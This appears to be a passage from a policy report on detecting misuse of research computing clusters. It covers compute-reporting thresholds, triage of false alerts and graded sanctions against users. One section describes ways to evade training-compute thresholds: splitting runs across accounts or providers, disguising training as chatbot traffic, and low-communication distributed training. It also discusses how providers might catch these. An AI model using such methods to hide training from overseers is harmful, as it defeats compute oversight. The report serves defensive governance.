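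Thresholds can still serve the purpose their supporters have in mind. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models in the world, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counts it as an advantage that they spare academic institutions and individual researchers. But an operator cannot use a rule designed to leave academic work alone to identify which academic work is risky. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not require an exceptionally large amount of computing.

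### How people might split a run, and how others might notice

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. One way to do this is structuring, which means dividing use among accounts or providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where people split a large payment into smaller ones that the bank does not have to report.

Seferis and Fist describe two ways of splitting a training run. In the first, one account partly trains the model and saves it, and another account, perhaps with a different provider, continues from the saved copy. In the second, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and periodically exchange training updates. They also discuss masking, where a user disguises training as something else, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that the job resembles a public chatbot.

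They argue that providers could probably detect all three. Providers would first compare each job with three limits: total computing, speed (FLOP per second), and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, a job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training", and a job below all of them is cleared. The limit on total computing has to be well below the legal threshold to catch the pieces of a split-up training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest 10^24.

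The method then adds up the compute used by all of one customer's jobs that might be training, over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. If any combination exceeds the legal threshold, or is fast enough to reach it within a few years, someone inspects the customer.

Adding up compute doesn't require a sophisticated classifier. Seferis and Fist argue that a user can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computing, speed and bandwidth that training requires, so a large run stays large however the user disguises it. Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier the previous section described, object that this defence fails if tenants can make training look like other work and the host doesn't recognise it. For frontier models, Seferis and Fist have the stronger argument, since hardly anyone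 runs a job of 10^24 FLOP and a regulator can investigate each one. With a lower threshold, many legitimate jobs exceed the limits, so the host has to distinguish training from simulation and the objection holds.

Seferis and Fist say their method could fail if separate groups of machines could train a model together while exchanging almost no data, because nothing would link the jobs. They cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but consider them too small to show that the technique would work for frontier models. The experiments used four servers with eight H100s each to train models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

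A job using 32 H100s is ordinary on a research cluster. If each site sent a full copy of a 1-billion-parameter model, about 2 gigabytes, every 500 training steps, and a step took two seconds, its traffic would average 16 megabits a second, about as much as one person streaming a film in 4K. Seferis and Fist would treat any outside traffic from a training job as suspicious, but many researchers send progress charts to an online dashboard while a job runs and back up saved models to another site.

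A training run split into consecutive jobs is even harder to tell from normal work, because research facilities often require such splitting. On the CAIS cluster, no job may exceed 48 hours without permission, so a month of training takes at least 15 jobs, each continuing from the last. A team whose allocation runs out halfway through will finish the run wherever it can get more hours.

### Testing the five assumptions

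Seferis and Fist argue from stated assumptions, without an experiment on real customers. Their assumptions are reasonable for companies that supply frontier computing, but most do not hold for research facilities.

| Assumption | At research facilities |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the run | Probably hundreds of clusters could host a run of 10^23 FLOP |
| Providers record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic | Mostly true, though a small cluster may keep only the scheduler's log |
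| Providers verify their customers | Mostly true within one institution, but the same person may have unrelated usernames at three sites |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, with coded identifiers in place of names | There is no such body for academic computing |
| The developer wants a finished model within about 18 months | A small model takes days or weeks, and a patient user could take years |

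Seferis and Fist want to slow secret training so much that the model is out of date when it is finished, though they do not claim to make such training impossible. They would therefore set the speed limit low enough that a run below it takes three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 10^18 FLOP per second. A cluster of 800 A100s has a combined peak of only 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so its operator could enforce the limit for years without flagging anyone.

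Suppose the operator adapts the method to a threshold of 10^23 FLOP instead. Three H100s running for three years at 40% utilisation would reach it, so the speed limit would have to be below the speed of three GPUs. The compute limit for a single job, at a hundredth of the threshold, would be 10^21 FLOP, which the 64 accelerators in the first example would use in 11 hours. Nearly every serious AI project would exceed one limit or the other. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs, which is workable if only a few providers and customers are involved, as they expect, but a facility with 900 projects would be inspecting its users all year.

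The method adds up the jobs of one customer, so it cannot link two people who work together under their own names. All providers must also give a user the same coded identifier, because otherwise a central body could not add up her jobs. The identity checks at each facility, described in the section on vetting, do not produce a common identifier by themselves.

Central reporting isn't yet normal among commercial clouds either. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. Amazon presumably had billing records for all of this use, but it became public only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would extend export controls to cloud services, could change part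 of this. If it became law and BIS wrote rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These checks would identify the customers, but someone would still have to add up their compute use.

### What facilities would have to share

Suppose a team trains one protein model in three places, at 40% utilisation in each. It uses 32 A100s at its university for 20 days (0.7 × 10^22 FLOP), 64 H100s on a national machine for 30 days (6.6 × 10^22), and 32 H100s through cloud credits for 25 days (2.8 × 10^22). No operator sees more than about two-thirds of the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the total is 1.01 × 10^23, just over it. The estimate could be off by up to a factor of two, so the true total could be anywhere from 5 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23. Anyone who keeps a record of these totals should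 therefore start asking questions at about half the threshold and should not treat a small excess as a violation.

To calculate that sum, each facility would have to share a project identifier that is the same at every facility, the type and number of accelerators, the start and end times, the number format if known, and how it estimated utilisation. It would not need to share code or data.

It would also have to record which model each run started from. Without this, a central office would add together unrelated jobs, and a laboratory with ten small projects would look like one large training run. Facilities could compare fingerprints of the saved files, since the last file from one site should match the first file loaded at the next. But researchers routinely convert files to other formats, which would change an exact fingerprint. Asking the team which model it started from is simpler,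 although the team could lie.

Some systems for this already exist. EGI's accounting system, APEL, collects usage records from sites across its European federation, and ACCESS's XDMoD service does much the same for the American machines that ACCESS allocates. They are mainly meant to show funders and managers who used what. They mainly record hours, but anyone who knows the chip model can convert hours to FLOP. They generally don't cover department servers or commercial credits, so such a system would record perhaps one of the three allocations held by the team above.

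Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud providers report each customer's total compute use twice a year, after checking it against the hours they billed. They think this would probably need a platform for providers to share information, because customers could spread their work among several of them. They base the idea on the financial sector, where institutions share key indicators of suspected fraud. Research facilities could also share information without building a central database. A centre with a specific doubt about a project would ask two or three others whether they host it too. This would expose far fewer researchers than a permanent record of everyone's work, and would take no work in most months. However, it would miss any project that didn't look odd to any centre.

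Keeping a permanent record would burden small facilities more than large ones. Avellar and Grunewald judged the costs of their proposals qualitatively, with companies in mind. As a rough guess, a university might spend 40 hours setting up an automatic export from the scheduler and two hours a month correcting errors, or 64 hours in the first year. That is about 0.2% of working time at a national centre with 20 staff, but about 8% in a department with one half-time administrator, who would have less time to help people get their jobs to run.

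Exempting small use would avoid most of this. Facilities could, for example, have to report only projects that used more than 10^22 FLOP in a quarter, or about 7,000 hours on an H100. A server with eight A100s, running non-stop at 40% utilisation, performs about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in three months, so a department with one such server would never have to report. Reaching 10^23 FLOP in a quarter through exempt servers would take 13 of them, which would mean persuading 13 departments to hand over their only server.

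Operators can start by asking teams, on the form for requesting or renewing an allocation, where else they are training the same model and roughly how many GPU-hours they expect to use there. This is much less work than keeping a shared record. Honest teams can answer in a minute, and their answers would give a fair picture of total use. A team that hides an allocation will leave it off the form, but if another centre later mentions the project, staff can compare what they hear with the team's written answer.

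## Checking an alert before acting on it

Most alerts from the checks described so far, from screening names to adding up FLOP, will concern legitimate work. Even a good test wrongly flags a few jobs per hundred, and a facility runs so many legitimate jobs that these false alerts outnumber the real cases. Staff who receive an alert should therefore start with records they already hold and work through several steps before anyone opens a researcher's files.

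### Why most alerts are false

For illustration, suppose a cluster runs 20,000 jobs in a month, 10 of which are misuse, and a monitoring tool catches 95% of misuse jobs and wrongly flags 3% of legitimate ones. On average, the tool flags 9.5 misuse jobs (10 × 0.95) and about 600 legitimate ones (19,990 × 0.03), so only about 1.6% of its alerts are correct.

Suppose staff run a second, independent check on every flagged job, and this check catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate jobs. About 8.6 misuse jobs and 6 legitimate ones would still be flagged, so 59% of the remaining alerts would be correct. Staff would have about 15 jobs to ask researchers about instead of 610. But the two checks together would miss about 1.5 of the ten misuse jobs, compared with 0.5 for the first check alone.

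An operator will not know the base rate, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Misuse among 20,000 jobs | True and false alerts after one check | Share that are right | True and false alerts after both | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 and 597 | 14% | 86 and 6 | 93% |
| 10 | 9.5 and 600 | 1.6% | 8.6 and 6 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.95 and 600 | 0.16% | 0.86 and 6 | 12% |

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to computer security, using a hypothetical small network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each affected ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belonged to an intrusion. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of one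 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

The detection rate mattered much less than the false-positive rate. When Axelsson lowered the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-positive rate, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66% to 58%. On the cluster, perfect detection would raise the share of correct alerts after one check from 1.56% to 1.64%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.1%. An operator choosing between two tools should usually compare their false-positive rates first.

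Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Detectors that flagged anything unusual had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than he required, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. Those tests are more than 25 years old, but according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear understanding of what counts as a low rate. An operator should therefore measure false-positive rates on its own systems.

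The 59% also depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that a legitimate job wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other legitimate job to be flagged by the second. Two classifiers that read the same GPU counters will probably wrongly flag the same unusual simulations. The second check wrongly flags 1% of all legitimate jobs, or about 200. In the worst case, all 200 are among the 600 that the first check flagged. About 200 false alerts then remain instead of 6, and only 4% of alerts are correct.

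Two checks can raise false alerts for the same innocent reason, even if they use different records. A researcher at a conference may log in from a new country and run an unusually large job the night before her talk, which would trip both a login check and a job-size check. Staff can test for this by running the second check on 200 jobs that the first check cleared and 200 that they have confirmed as false alerts. If it flags two of the first group and 40 of the second, its false-positive rate on alerts is 20%. In the example, about 120 false alerts would remain, and 7% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

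Counting alerts by job can also mislead staff about how many people are involved. All ten misuse jobs might come from one account. One volunteer in the LUMI trial submitted 11,782 jobs, and a false-positive rate of 3% would produce about 350 false alerts for that person. Staff should open one case per project rather than per job, and plan their time by the number of cases.

### From the project description to the researcher's files

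An inquiry should proceed from the steps that disturb a researcher least to those that disturb her most. For example, the humanities project mentioned earlier declared that it would use an already trained language model to sort historical letters, but an alert shows that it has been training a model on eight GPUs for six days.

Staff first compare the alert with the approved project and make sure it belongs to the right job and is not a duplicate. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that parallel work can make a cluster log the same event many times, and that an overloaded login node may result from a user's mistake rather than an attack. Staff then read the project description, any declaration of sensitive work, and their notes on earlier alerts. These checks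 take a few minutes and disturb nobody. The letters project declared no training, so the case stays open.

Next, they check whether the person who submitted the job is still on the project, whether she connected from her usual network, and whether anyone added a new key to her account just before the job started. If she logs in through her university or a shared login service, the university or service holds part of the login record. GÉANT, the European research-network organisation, publishes security contacts for several such services, including CERN's and EGI's. In its *Incident Response Procedure*, AAF, Australia's research login federation, prompts operators to decide where to store such contacts and how to keep them up to date, which is much easier to do before an incident.

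If the logins look normal, staff ask the researcher or the principal investigator, the senior researcher responsible for the project. It is useful to name the job, its dates and what it seems to be doing, and to ask how it fits the project. If the team answers that it fine-tuned the model on a sample of the letters, staff can check this against the size of the job and the software it loaded. If the answer matches, they can update the project description and close the case. A missing reply is weak evidence of misuse, since researchers go on leave and do fieldwork.

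Staff should seek authority to inspect code or data only if the answer is missing or doesn't fit the records. Their request should state which misuse they suspect, what the earlier steps showed, which files they want to open, who will read them and when the permission expires. It should also state what finding would settle the matter. For the two protein jobs discussed earlier, that finding could only be in the data. If staff cannot name anything in the files that would change their next step, they have no reason to open them.

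Sometimes the order has to change. If a job is attacking another organisation's computers, staff must contain it before they ask what it is for. If the logins suggest a stolen account, staff should phone the owner instead of emailing. If they suspect the principal investigator, a head of department or research-integrity officer should confirm what the project is supposed to be doing.

An alert with little potential for harm can often wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between responding to every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. For example, a facility might open a case on a job that may not match its project only if a second alert follows within a week, but it would not wait if the alert concerned a scan of outside computers.

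### Who decides and how quickly

Trusted CI, a US centre that helps research organisations with cybersecurity, has published the *Incident Response Policy and Procedures* it uses for its own services. Under the policy, last reviewed in May 2021, the chief information security officer leads the response. A deputy has the same authority, so the response isn't delayed when the officer is on holiday. The centre's directors decide whom to notify outside the team, when and how.

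The first person to respond estimates the severity, and the team can revise it later. In a high-severity case, the security officer immediately phones whoever maintains the affected system. In a medium-severity case, the officer phones during business hours and emails at other times. In a low-severity case, the officer waits until business hours. Suspected exposure of personal data counts as high severity, as does a successful break-in that has probably lasted more than a week.

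A research facility would need to change parts of Trusted CI's approach to incidents. Trusted CI treats any suspected insider threat as high severity, but nearly every user of a research cluster is an insider. Under that rule, a student's stray job would get the same severity rating as stolen patient records. Trusted CI also ranks keeping services available fifth among its six goals, although its director can change the order for a particular incident. A facility that exists to provide access might rank availability higher when it suspects one of its own users of working outside a project.

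NIST's guidance leaves much of the detail to operators. The draft by Guo and colleagues covers 288 security controls and adapts 60 of them to research clusters, but adds nothing specific to clusters on incident response or routine log review. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026) also adapts 60. For incidents, operators can use NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a 2012 edition. Trusted CI's severity levels come from NIST's earlier guidance, so operators who borrow them should check them against the new guide.

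The draft recommends the most detailed logging on the machines that administrators use to run the cluster, less on login nodes, and the least on compute nodes. That makes sense against intruders who want to take over the system, but misuse by authorised users happens mainly on compute nodes. An operator who follows the advice should therefore still keep scheduler records and accelerator counters long enough to investigate an alert.

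The table shows how a small facility could divide the work. The times are suggestions for cases with no sign of immediate harm.

| Step | Who decides | What to record | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the project | Staff member on duty | The alert, the rule behind it, and the reason for closing or continuing | Next working day |
| Check account and logins | Security officer or deputy | Which records they opened, and what they found | Same day as the mismatch |
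| Ask the researcher | Security officer, with someone who knows the project | The question, the channel, the answer, and how staff checked it | Contact within one working day; allow three for a reply |
| Inspect code or data | A named official outside the operations team | The written request, its limits, and the files staff opened | Decision within two working days |

The public version of Trusted CI's policy has no rule on who may authorise opening a user's files. The facility should name someone to make that decision in advance, along with a deputy, because staff who have spent a week on a case are poor judges of whether their suspicion justifies reading someone's unpublished work.

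Trusted CI advises responders to log their actions with times and observations, on paper if an intruder could read the computer records. Recording why staff closed a case is at least as useful as recording why they opened it. A specific note, unlike "looks fine", helps the next person: "fine-tuning run, confirmed by the principal investigator, 8 GPUs until 14 March" lets staff close the next alert on the same run in a minute.

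### When staff stop reading alerts

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms computer security staff would tolerate, so he turned to studies of people who supervise power stations, steel mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device once half its alarms are false. In the cluster example, 41% of alarms are still false after both checks. Axelsson also repeated old advice that burglars should break in while a building is in normal use, when guards are accustomed to false alarms, and the equivalent on a cluster would be the week before a big conference deadline.

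Not everyone agrees that false alarms do this much damage. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, which argued that false positives had no significant effect on the operation of the security operations centres (SOCs) it considered. That finding may not apply to universities, because SOC staff are employed to watch for attacks and handle alarms, while a university administrator may have to check alarms alongside other work, such as repairing disks and helping students install software.

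In the 2026 study's own experiment, researchers showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own systems and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct justification. Twelve people at one centre are too few to generalise from. Still, if a facility's staff made mistakes on 17% of 600 false alerts, they would wrongly pursue about 100 of them. Correct decisions that nobody can explain are also a problem, because the flagged researcher cannot respond to the reasoning and colleagues cannot check it.

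In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how security operations center analysts see their alarms and concluded that tools that produce interpretable, meaningful alarms would reduce burnout and improve decisions. On a research cluster, an alert reading "training on 8 GPUs for six days; project declared inference only" is more useful than one reading "anomaly score 0.87".

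An operator can check whether staff still read alerts by planting some. With permission from the facility's management, someone outside the monitoring team runs harmless jobs that should trigger an alert, such as a mining program that connects to a dummy server. They then count how many jobs the tool flags and how many of those alerts staff follow up. If the tool flags 95% of misuse but staff follow up only 60% of its alerts, the facility detects 57% of misuse (0.95 × 0.6). If staff follow up 12 of 20 planted alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so it is better to combine results from several months.

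Staff should know that tests happen, though not when, so that the first one they discover doesn't feel like a trap. A supervisor can look at how long each alert waits and how many cases staff close within seconds. A sudden rise in quick closures may mean that staff have learned to recognise a common false alarm, or that they have stopped investigating alerts properly. Reading ten of the closed cases will usually show which.

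### Repeated alerts on the same research field

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a few people. Suppose that, in the illustrative cluster, one group's simulations account for 400 of the legitimate jobs and 120 of the 600 false alerts. The tool would wrongly flag 30% of that group's jobs and about 2.5% of everyone else's, but the facility would still report an average of 3%.

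False alerts are most likely in fields whose normal work resembles a listed form of misuse, such as security research, protein design and the study of cryptocurrencies. Groups that write all their own software may also get more alerts from tools that look for familiar programs. Guo and colleagues say a list of approved software may be impractical where users bring or develop their own, because it would need constant updating. Most alerts for foreign logins will involve people travelling for fieldwork or to see their families.

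These researchers lose time and become worried. If each of the 120 alerts led to an email that took 15 minutes to answer, the group would lose 30 hours a month. Some would split their jobs or stop using certain tools to avoid triggering alerts, which would make their work harder to interpret.

To find such groups, the operator can count false alerts per 1,000 jobs by field and by project, and separately count how many researchers staff contacted. At a false-alert rate of 3%, a group that runs 400 jobs a month should get about 12 false alerts, give or take three or four by chance, so 16 would be unremarkable but 120 would stand out. But jobs from one project resemble one another, so chance variation between groups is larger than this calculation assumes, and one doctoral student's script could produce a moderately high count.

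*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* argues that false positives deserve as thorough an analysis as true positives. Staff can record the cause of each false alert and review the most common causes every month. If most of the group's alerts come from one simulation program, staff can adjust the tool to recognize that program's normal behavior in that project, and set a date to review the change. Exempting the whole field would be quicker, but people could then avoid monitoring by passing off their jobs as work in that field. The operator should also rerun the planted jobs after each change to check whether the tool still catches them.

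### Warning an intruder by asking

Before asking a researcher to explain an alert, staff should copy the alert and the scheduler records to the separate machine that holds the spare login history. Asking gives a dishonest researcher time to delete files, and if an intruder controls the account, the intruder may see the email first. Making the copies takes minutes, and a warned intruder can then remove much less of the evidence.

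How staff then ask about the alert should depend on what they suspect. For a routine mismatch, they should email the researcher. For a possible stolen account, they should phone a number from the university's directory, because an intruder may have changed the contact details on the account. If several facilities may be involved, responders following AAF's procedure share signs of the intrusion with affected organisations through their security contacts. Public notices should reveal less. AARC's *Security Incident Response Procedure*, a template for research infrastructures, limits announcements of suspended services to the words "Security operations in progress" unless the infrastructure's security contact agrees to more.

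A facility could also choose ten projects at random each month and ask each about one recent job, so that people who receive a question don't know whether an alert prompted it. From the answers, the operator would learn how often unflagged jobs differ from their descriptions, which would help in judging mismatches elsewhere. This would mean sending ten short emails a month to people who have probably done nothing wrong, so the facility should explain the practice when it grants the allocation.

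Staff can measure how often asking about an alert tips somebody off by comparing the time of the first question in each confirmed case with the times of any later deletions, cancelled jobs or new logins. A small facility may have only one or two confirmed cases a year, which is too few to calculate a rate, but it can also run exercises. Trusted CI's security staff hold one every month, usually as a discussion around a table, and include other selected staff once a year. In an exercise of this kind, a colleague could play an intruder who reads the victim's email, while the organiser counts how many participants email the victim before saving the logs.

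## Restricting access by degrees

If staff still suspect misuse after checking an alert, they have to decide how much access to take away and for how long. They can close the account, slow the user's jobs, limit her GPUs or block her outside connections. Graded restriction means choosing among such steps according to the evidence and the possible harm. A mild step disrupts an innocent researcher's work only a little, so staff can take it on weaker evidence than they would need for a suspension.

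An operator has these choices because it keeps the machines. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, used this point to advise the US Commerce Department on export controls. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any stage, which is impossible with a chip already sold. It can also target restrictions more precisely, because it can check who each customer is and how much computing they use. Heim and Egan therefore proposed barring organisations on the Entity List, rather than whole countries, from renting very large amounts of computing.

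A research operator has the same advantage, but switching off an account only stops future computing. The 42-minute protein job in the earlier example produces a small file, so a user could download the finished model before anyone read the alert. Restricting access quickly helps more against mining, intrusions and long training runs, because much of the harm is still to come when staff notice them.

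### Eight steps from mild to severe

The table shows a scheme that a research facility could adopt. The time limits are suggestions.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who may impose it | How long it lasts | Data and unfinished jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A mismatch that staff have checked against the project | Staff member on duty | Three working days for a reply | No change |
| Lower priority | No convincing reply, or obvious waste of machines | Staff member on duty | One week | Running jobs finish; queued jobs wait longer |
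| Cap on accelerators or hours | A specific doubt about the size of the work | Security officer or deputy | Two weeks | Running jobs finish; larger jobs stay in the queue |
| Limited network access | Outside connections that nobody can explain | Security officer; duty staff during an attack | Three days, then a review | Files stay usable on the cluster; jobs that need outside data may fail |
| Review before a job runs | Repeated mismatches, or work outside a sensitive project's declaration | Security officer, with someone who knows the field | One month | Staff hold queued jobs until they approve them |
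| Temporary suspension | Misuse more likely than not, or urgent danger to others | Duty staff for 24 hours; after that, a named official | Five working days, renewable | Jobs save their progress and stop; staff preserve the data |
| Closure of the project | Confirmed misuse, after the team has had a chance to answer | A committee with members from outside the operations team | Permanent, subject to appeal | Team can retrieve harmless data for a year |
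| Referral to authorities | Good reason to believe that someone broke the law, or a legal duty to report | The institution's lawyers or a named official | Up to the authority | Staff preserve evidence and take legal advice before releasing anything |

Staff can skip steps and choose the one that suits the misuse. A cap would not stop the protein job, which needs one GPU for less than an hour. Blocking outside connections would usually stop a mining program from earning anything. Review before a job runs is the mildest step that might catch the protein job, if the reviewer understands the data, but it takes the most staff time. Some users submit thousands of jobs, so staff would have to approve a script and its inputs once and let the user repeat the job.

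Temporary restrictions should expire unless someone renews them. Otherwise a cap can easily outlast the doubt that led to it, because the person who imposed it has moved on to other work.

### Rules at Marlowe and elsewhere

Marlowe is Stanford University's cluster of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Stanford's *Marlowe Usage Violations* bans running heavy work on the login nodes. It also bans opening a route into the cluster that bypasses its password and two-factor login, as some private networks and remote-control tools for AI assistants do. If a user breaks these rules, a system administrator may temporarily suspend access if necessary to maintain the system's integrity. Stanford decides further consequences case by case, up to loss of access for the user and the whole project.

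Stanford's university-wide *Computer and Network Usage Policy* gives administrators a little more discretion, allowing them to suspend access if they believe it is "necessary or appropriate". But only the chief information security officer, or someone that officer designates, may authorise an inspection to enforce the policy. The officer refers violations to Student Affairs for students, to the supervisor for staff, and to the dean for faculty. This division of powers lets an administrator stop an attack at night without also investigating the user or judging the case. Neither document sets a maximum length for a suspension, so a student who loses access "temporarily" cannot tell when she will get it back.

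The *Inappropriate Use Policy* of NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, is more specific. After a first incident, staff contact the user, explain the problem and help her fix it. They stop her from running new jobs or storing new data only if the effect on other users is severe, and they restore access once she has acknowledged the situation and agreed on a remedy. After a second incident, they also talk to her line manager or the project's sponsor. A third leads to a suspension of at least a month while the people responsible negotiate a remedy. If she works on several projects, she loses access only to the one concerned, unless she continues the misuse from another.

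NLR bases its steps on the number of incidents and the effect on other users. This suits the misuse it had in mind, such as exhausting shared storage or evading the scheduler's limits, but the number of incidents is a poor guide to more dangerous misuse. Someone who attacks another site should get more than a friendly email, even for a first offense. Counting incidents can also be too harsh on confused beginners, who can make three mistakes in a week without harming anyone. NLR partly avoids this by defining inappropriate use as something a person does knowingly, after warnings.

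Facilities also differ over whether to act or ask first. ICER, which runs Michigan State University's cluster, interrupts jobs and suspends accounts that interfere with the system, then tries to reach the user, although its staff recognise that the interference is often unintentional. CLAAUDIA, at Aalborg, asks first. Acting first makes sense when one person's program is freezing a login node for everybody. Asking first is better when a job merely fails to match its project description, because a few more hours of running will seldom hurt anyone.

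Under the University of Bristol's *HPC Usage Policy*, staff can delete a harmful job without warning, but a committee, the HPC Executive, decides whether to suspend the user. A committee is slower than staff acting alone, but it is less likely to suspend someone out of irritation.

A suspension can also spread beyond one facility. Users who violate the rules of ACCESS or of a centre that provides its machines may lose access to both. FABRIC, an American network testbed, may notify a user's university or the NSF of a violation, and its operators may act before they have contacted everyone involved. A centre that passes on a report should state whether it has confirmed the misuse or only suspects it, so that a false alarm at one site doesn't shut a researcher out of others.

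### Mild limits that facilities already use

Operators can easily lower a user's priority, because schedulers already do this routinely. UMBC, a university in Maryland, automatically gives lower priority to groups that have used more than their monthly share of its cluster. At Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York, users whose allocation has run out can use a free queue for three months, but the scheduler may interrupt their jobs when others need the machines. Operators could move a researcher under suspicion to such a queue for a week, which would delay their work somewhat without cutting off their access.

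Usage caps are also common. General accounts at Michigan State may use up to 10,000 GPU-hours, according to ICER's *GPU and CPU Usage Limitation Imposed on General Accounts*. That cap would seriously hinder training a large model, but it is enough to run the 42-minute protein job about 14,000 times.

Some facilities automate the whole sequence. The biomedical research institute Wistar protects its login nodes with a program it describes in *Arbiter2*. A user who overloads a node first gets an email warning. If she does it again within three hours, the program cuts her processor and memory limits to 60% of normal for an hour, and a third violation within three hours cuts them to 20% for two hours. Normal limits then return without her having to ask. A process that exceeds the reduced memory limit ends at once, so even this small penalty can destroy unsaved work.

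The University of Virginia phased in its penalties for leaving GPUs idle. Under UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* (2025), staff began emailing users on 12 August 2025 if their jobs left a GPU idle for hours, but did not start ending such jobs until 16 September. Even then, users get two warnings first and can ask for an exemption if their work legitimately needs the GPU later in the job. The five weeks of warnings without penalties gave users time to fix their scripts. An operator introducing a misuse alert could also start with warnings alone and count how many legitimate jobs the alert would have stopped.

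### Choosing between a cap and a suspension

Suppose that misuse costs 100 units if nobody intervenes. A cap prevents 80% of that and costs an innocent user 2. A suspension prevents all of it and costs an innocent user 20. If p is the chance that the alert is right, the expected losses are:

| Response | Expected loss | Alert 1.6% likely to be right | Alert 59% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
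| No restriction | 100p | 1.6 | 59.0 |
| Cap | 20p + 2(1 − p) | 2.3 | 12.6 |
| Suspension | 20(1 − p) | 19.7 | 8.2 |

The cap is better than no restriction when 2(1 − p) < 80p, or when p is above 2/82 (about 2.4%). Suspension is better than the cap when 18(1 − p) < 20p, or when p is above 18/38 (about 47%).

The two percentages in the table come from the earlier example, in which 1.6% of alerts were right after one check and 59% after two independent checks. After one check, staff should restrict nobody, because even the mild cap would do more harm than good. Suspending every user with an alert would prevent 950 units of misuse, but the 600 false alerts would lead to 12,000 units of harm.

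Staff can still run the second check. If they then suspend only the users it also flags, the six remaining false alerts cost 120 units and the roughly one missed case of misuse costs 95. The total is 215, compared with 950 if they do nothing, so the second check is worth running on all 610 alerts if each check costs less than about 1.2 units.

When 59% of the remaining alerts are right, suspension beats the cap by only 4.4 units. The cap would be better if suspending an innocent user did more than about 31 units of harm, rather than 20. It would also be better if the two checks tended to make the same mistakes and only 7% of the remaining alerts were right, as in one version of the earlier example.

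Operators can easily underestimate the harm a wrong suspension causes. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's software. Google restored access within seven minutes of Railway's emergency support request, according to webhosting.today (2026), but the outage lasted about eight hours. Restarting Railway's services took most of that time, partly because GitHub, the code-hosting service Railway used for logins, began limiting the many repeated login attempts.

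Reports differ on why Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) mentions suspicious activity, while InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway had done nothing to trigger the suspension, which was part of an automated action against several accounts. A research job that stops for seven minutes can also lose hours of unsaved work and its place in the queue, though few research projects have three million users depending on them, as Railway did.

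### When the possible harm is enormous

A harm of 100 might be reasonable for mining or work outside a project. Suppose instead that the alert concerns a biological model that could contribute to a disaster, and the harm from misuse is one million. If the other figures stay the same, the cap is better than no restriction when the chance of misuse is above one in 400,000, and suspension is better than the cap when it is above about one in 11,000. The alert that was 1.6% likely to be right, which justified no restriction before, now justifies immediate suspension.

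This calculation becomes a problem when we apply it to people with no alert. We supposed earlier that one protein job in 100,000 was harmful. If a harmful job left unrestricted causes a loss of one million, the expected loss is 10 from leaving a protein job alone and about 4 from capping it, so the calculation favours capping every protein project on the cluster. If the loss is ten million, the expected loss is 100 with no restriction, 22 with a cap and 20 with suspension, so the calculation favours suspending every protein researcher before any of them has done anything unusual.

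Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any restriction. Nobody can measure whether a disaster would cause one million units of harm or ten million, or whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in a billion, so anyone who favours a restriction can choose figures that support it.

The calculation should include the benefits lost when research is stopped. If a vaccine project has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a disaster of the same size, stopping it permanently loses an expected benefit of 100. That cancels out the expected harm avoided, leaving only the loss to the researcher. The calculation also assumes that a cap prevents 80% of the harm and that suspension prevents all of it. For the protein job, a cap might prevent none of the harm, and a suspended user could rent a GPU elsewhere the same afternoon.

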